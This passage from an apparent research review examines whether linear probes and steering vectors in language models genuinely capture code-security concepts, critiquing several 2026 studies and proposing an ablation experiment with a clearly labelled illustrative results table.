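The claim about early layers needs a closer look, because a probe can succeed there without any analysis of the program. At layer 0, before any attention step, the vector for a token is simply its embedding, a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up. Some models also add information about position. Let $e_k$ be the embedding of token $k$ and $c_k$ the number of times it occurs in a program of $T$ tokens. A linear probe on the average layer-0 vector then computes

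$$w \cdot \bar{h}^{(0)} + b = b + \sum_k \frac{c_k}{T}\,(w \cdot e_k).$$

This is a word-count classifier with one weight per token. It can separate programs containing `UnsafeLoader` from those containing `safe_load`, but it cannot take into account who controls the file. A probe on a single layer-0 vector has even less information. If both programs end with the same marker, their final vectors are identical and the AUC is exactly 0.5, unless the model adds position information. Success at layer 0 can therefore show only that certain tokens are present.

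"Earliest layers" could also mean layers just after the first attention steps, which do combine information from different tokens. Pairs with the same tokens in a different order can show where a probe starts to use such combinations:

```python
# check before extraction
check_names(tar, folder)
tar.extractall(folder)

# check after extraction
tar.extractall(folder)
check_names(tar, folder)
```

If `check_names` raises an error for hostile names, the first version stops the attack and the second detects it too late. The word counts are the same, so an averaged layer-0 probe without position information must score both versions the same. The earliest layer whose probe ranks such pairs correctly on new tasks is the first with evidence that it encodes more than vocabulary.

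*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) describes Sandoval's vectors as coming from contrasting instructions, one asking for a secure implementation and one for an insecure one. If the probes used the same prompts, they could detect the instruction itself at layer 0. The problem is clear in the blog post *A steering vector for SQL injection vulnerabilities in Phi 1*, where the vulnerable prompt has the heading "Insecure Example" and asks for a function named `search_for_customer_insecure`. The post identifies the layers that matter using sets of "safe" and "unsafe" tokens, but the unsafe set includes quotation marks, plus signs and braces, which are common in harmless code.

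The steering results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the middle layers are idle. Yan and Yao changed the residual stream at layer 10 of 32 and reduced the share of programs vulnerable to cross-site scripting from 54.9% to 23.5%, so later layers clearly responded to the change. Sandoval's account could still be right if the model's natural signal is too weak to have an effect and the added vector is much stronger. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the natural signal from the middle layers and see whether the programs change.

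Success at the last layer says little about security, because a linear step turns that layer's vector into next-token scores. If $U$ is the matrix for that step, and leaving aside rescaling, adding $v$ gives

$$U(h + v) = Uh + Uv.$$

The second term is the same at every position, so the vector acts as a fixed list of bonuses and penalties for tokens. If it raises the score of `safe_load` by 2 relative to `load`, the odds of the safe call are multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If these are the only two options, a 20% probability of the safe call rises to 65%. Anyone could write such a list by hand without knowing whether the model represents danger. The exact point where the vector is added matters, because the last layer can still adapt the effect to the context if the vector enters before that layer's computation.

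The suggested competition between formatting and security would be easy to test. Yan and Yao's ordinary prompt tells the model to return only code. If that requirement competes with security, removing it while keeping the task the same should lower the vulnerability rate. If the rate stays the same, habit is the simpler explanation. Sandoval lists as an open question whether the single-layer result holds across architectures and model sizes.

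### Other vectors, and methods that retrain or repair

Yu and colleagues, whose SVEN probes were described earlier, report that combining corrections for different types of flaw during generation raised the share of secure programs from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B by 8.9%. The model's score on the HumanEval programming problems also rose by 2.1%. SVEN consists of human-written code, so directions found while a model reads code can apparently affect the code it writes. However, the gain is modest and could come from the model favouring familiar safe functions.

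Wendlinger and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. Their concept vector comes from the model's choice between two snippets, so function names alone can't produce it. If adding this vector makes new code more secure, that links the model's judgment of code to its writing of code more closely than a vector averaged over finished programs can.

Lu and colleagues compared their own method with this idea and Sandoval's on cryptographic code. They use 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, each pair differing in one decision, such as whether to use SHA-256 or SHA-1. They subtract the insecure version's average activations from the secure version's, scale the differences to the same length, and look for one direction that most of them share. The table gives the percentage of new programs with a secure choice, whether or not the program was otherwise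 valid.

| Model | No steering | Choice between snippets (Wendlinger and colleagues) | Contrasting instructions (Sandoval) | Program pairs (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.1 | 75.5 | 66.6 | 77.1 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2 | 63.2 | 60.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 68.7 |

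The vector from choices between snippets had a large effect in Llama and almost none in the last two models. This is some evidence that judging and writing are linked in Llama, but not that they are linked in general. The comparison also favours Lu and colleagues' method, because they rebuilt the other vectors from their own material, used one shared vector where Sandoval had one per flaw, and kept the same layer and strength throughout. They acknowledge that separate tuning could improve the other vectors' results, so the small gains in the Sandoval column don't refute the 74%.

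The shared direction also worked on types of misuse that Lu and colleagues had left out when building it. The gains were 3.9 to 13.2 points, compared with 5.3 to 15.0 when all types were included. A list of replacements for one function couldn't do this. But four of the ten types (keys, initialization vectors, salts and random output) involve predictable values where the program needs unpredictable ones, so leaving out salts still leaves three similar types in the training data. Leaving out all four at once would be a harder test.

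Lu and colleagues also reversed the vector, which made the code less secure in all five models. They take these opposite effects as causal evidence that the direction represents cryptographic misuse. The experiment shows that the direction affects the code, but for small pushes, any vector that makes a secure function more likely will make it less likely when reversed, whatever the vector represents. Their main comparison has no random vectors, and the push is not small. One unit of strength equals the total spread of the activations over all dimensions. If that spread were even across Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a one-unit push would be 64 standard deviations along a single direction.

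*GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a model judge whether code is secure, finds the neurons whose weights most affect its error on this task, and trains only those neurons on secure code. It reports up to 2.5 times as much secure code as from the original model, with over 4,700 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning. This would be evidence of a link between judging and writing code if training the same number of random neurons helped much less. Even then, it would show only what the chosen neurons can learn to do, and they might not have influenced the original model's code.

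*Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (2026) proposes a method that identifies stored knowledge that contributes to vulnerable code and repairs the model's computation only when the model begins to access that knowledge. To test whether the signal affects what the model writes, it would be useful to compare how often the method intervenes in programs that would otherwise have been vulnerable with how often it intervenes in programs that would have been secure anyway.

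### Changing the signal before the flaw

A stronger test would change the signal before the model reaches the flaw, then let it write the rest without intervention. In the tar task, the researcher can fix the prompt and the code up to `with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:`, from which this model writes both secure and vulnerable continuations, and change only the activations of this shared beginning. Most steering studies intervene at every generated token, including the one just before the model chooses between `safe_load` and `load`, where a vector can directly change which function it chooses. In this test, any effect has to reach the later code through attention.

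The researcher should remove the signal as well as add to it. Let $u$ be the signal's direction, scaled to length 1, and $m$ the average value of $u \cdot x$ over secure and vulnerable programs. Then

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x - m)\,u$$

sets the reading to its average and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. If the programs change, the model was using something along $u$. If they don't, the researcher has to fit a new probe to the altered activations, including those at later layers. A probe that still succeeds means that the information survived elsewhere, and the failed intervention then says little.

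Running the same intervention on both kinds of `pickle.loads` task described earlier, one with uploaded data and one with the program's own private file, would test whether it simply makes the model avoid certain functions. Suppose the model uses `pickle` in 50% of programs for both tasks without the intervention. If the intervention lowers this to 20% for both, the vector has reduced the use of `pickle` whether or not it is dangerous. If the share falls to 20% for uploads but only to 45% for private files, the effect depends on whether loading the data is dangerous.

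The researcher can also test whether the signal affects the model's judgement of code. They take one vulnerable program, change the signal at its tokens, and ask the model whether any input could cause harm. The program is held fixed because steering the model as it writes produces different code, and a different verdict may only reflect the different text. The intervention is off during the question and the answer. If the model names the flaw less often when the signal is removed, it was using the signal to judge the program. The researcher also asks whether the function extracts ordinary files. If that answer changes, the intervention has damaged more than the model's ability to recognise danger.

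The percentages below are invented to show what the results might look like. The first three columns describe new continuations of the tar function and add up to 100. The last column gives the share of answers that name the flaw in the fixed program.

| Intervention | Works, secure | Works, vulnerable | Doesn't work | Names the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Signal removed | 35 | 54 | 11 | 30 |
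| Random vectors | 49 | 39 | 12 | 68 |
| Correctness vector | 53 | 41 | 6 | 69 |

In this example, removing the signal raises the share of working programs that are vulnerable from 44% to 61% and makes the model miss the flaw more often. The model therefore uses the signal both to judge code and to avoid the flaw. If the last column had stayed at 70, the vector would have affected only what the model writes, and a preference for certain code would explain that effect. If removal had made the code more secure, the signal would have been part of the reason the model omits the check.

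Random vectors are a fair control only if they move the activations as far as the real intervention does. Realistic ones can be made by swapping the secure and vulnerable labels in a random half of the training pairs and recomputing the mean difference. If the real vector is no different from 19 such vectors, its effect has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The correctness vector needs the same treatment, since Yan and Yao's results suggest that it can reduce vulnerabilities too. It should also be tested alone, without a safety vector.

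Detecting a fall in the vulnerability rate from 40% to 30% with 80% power takes about 360 independent programs per condition, and more if many come from the same task. Automatic tests make it practical to check that many programs for the tar function. Most of the work would be finding enough other tasks on which the model sometimes writes the flaw, and a harmless counterpart for each.
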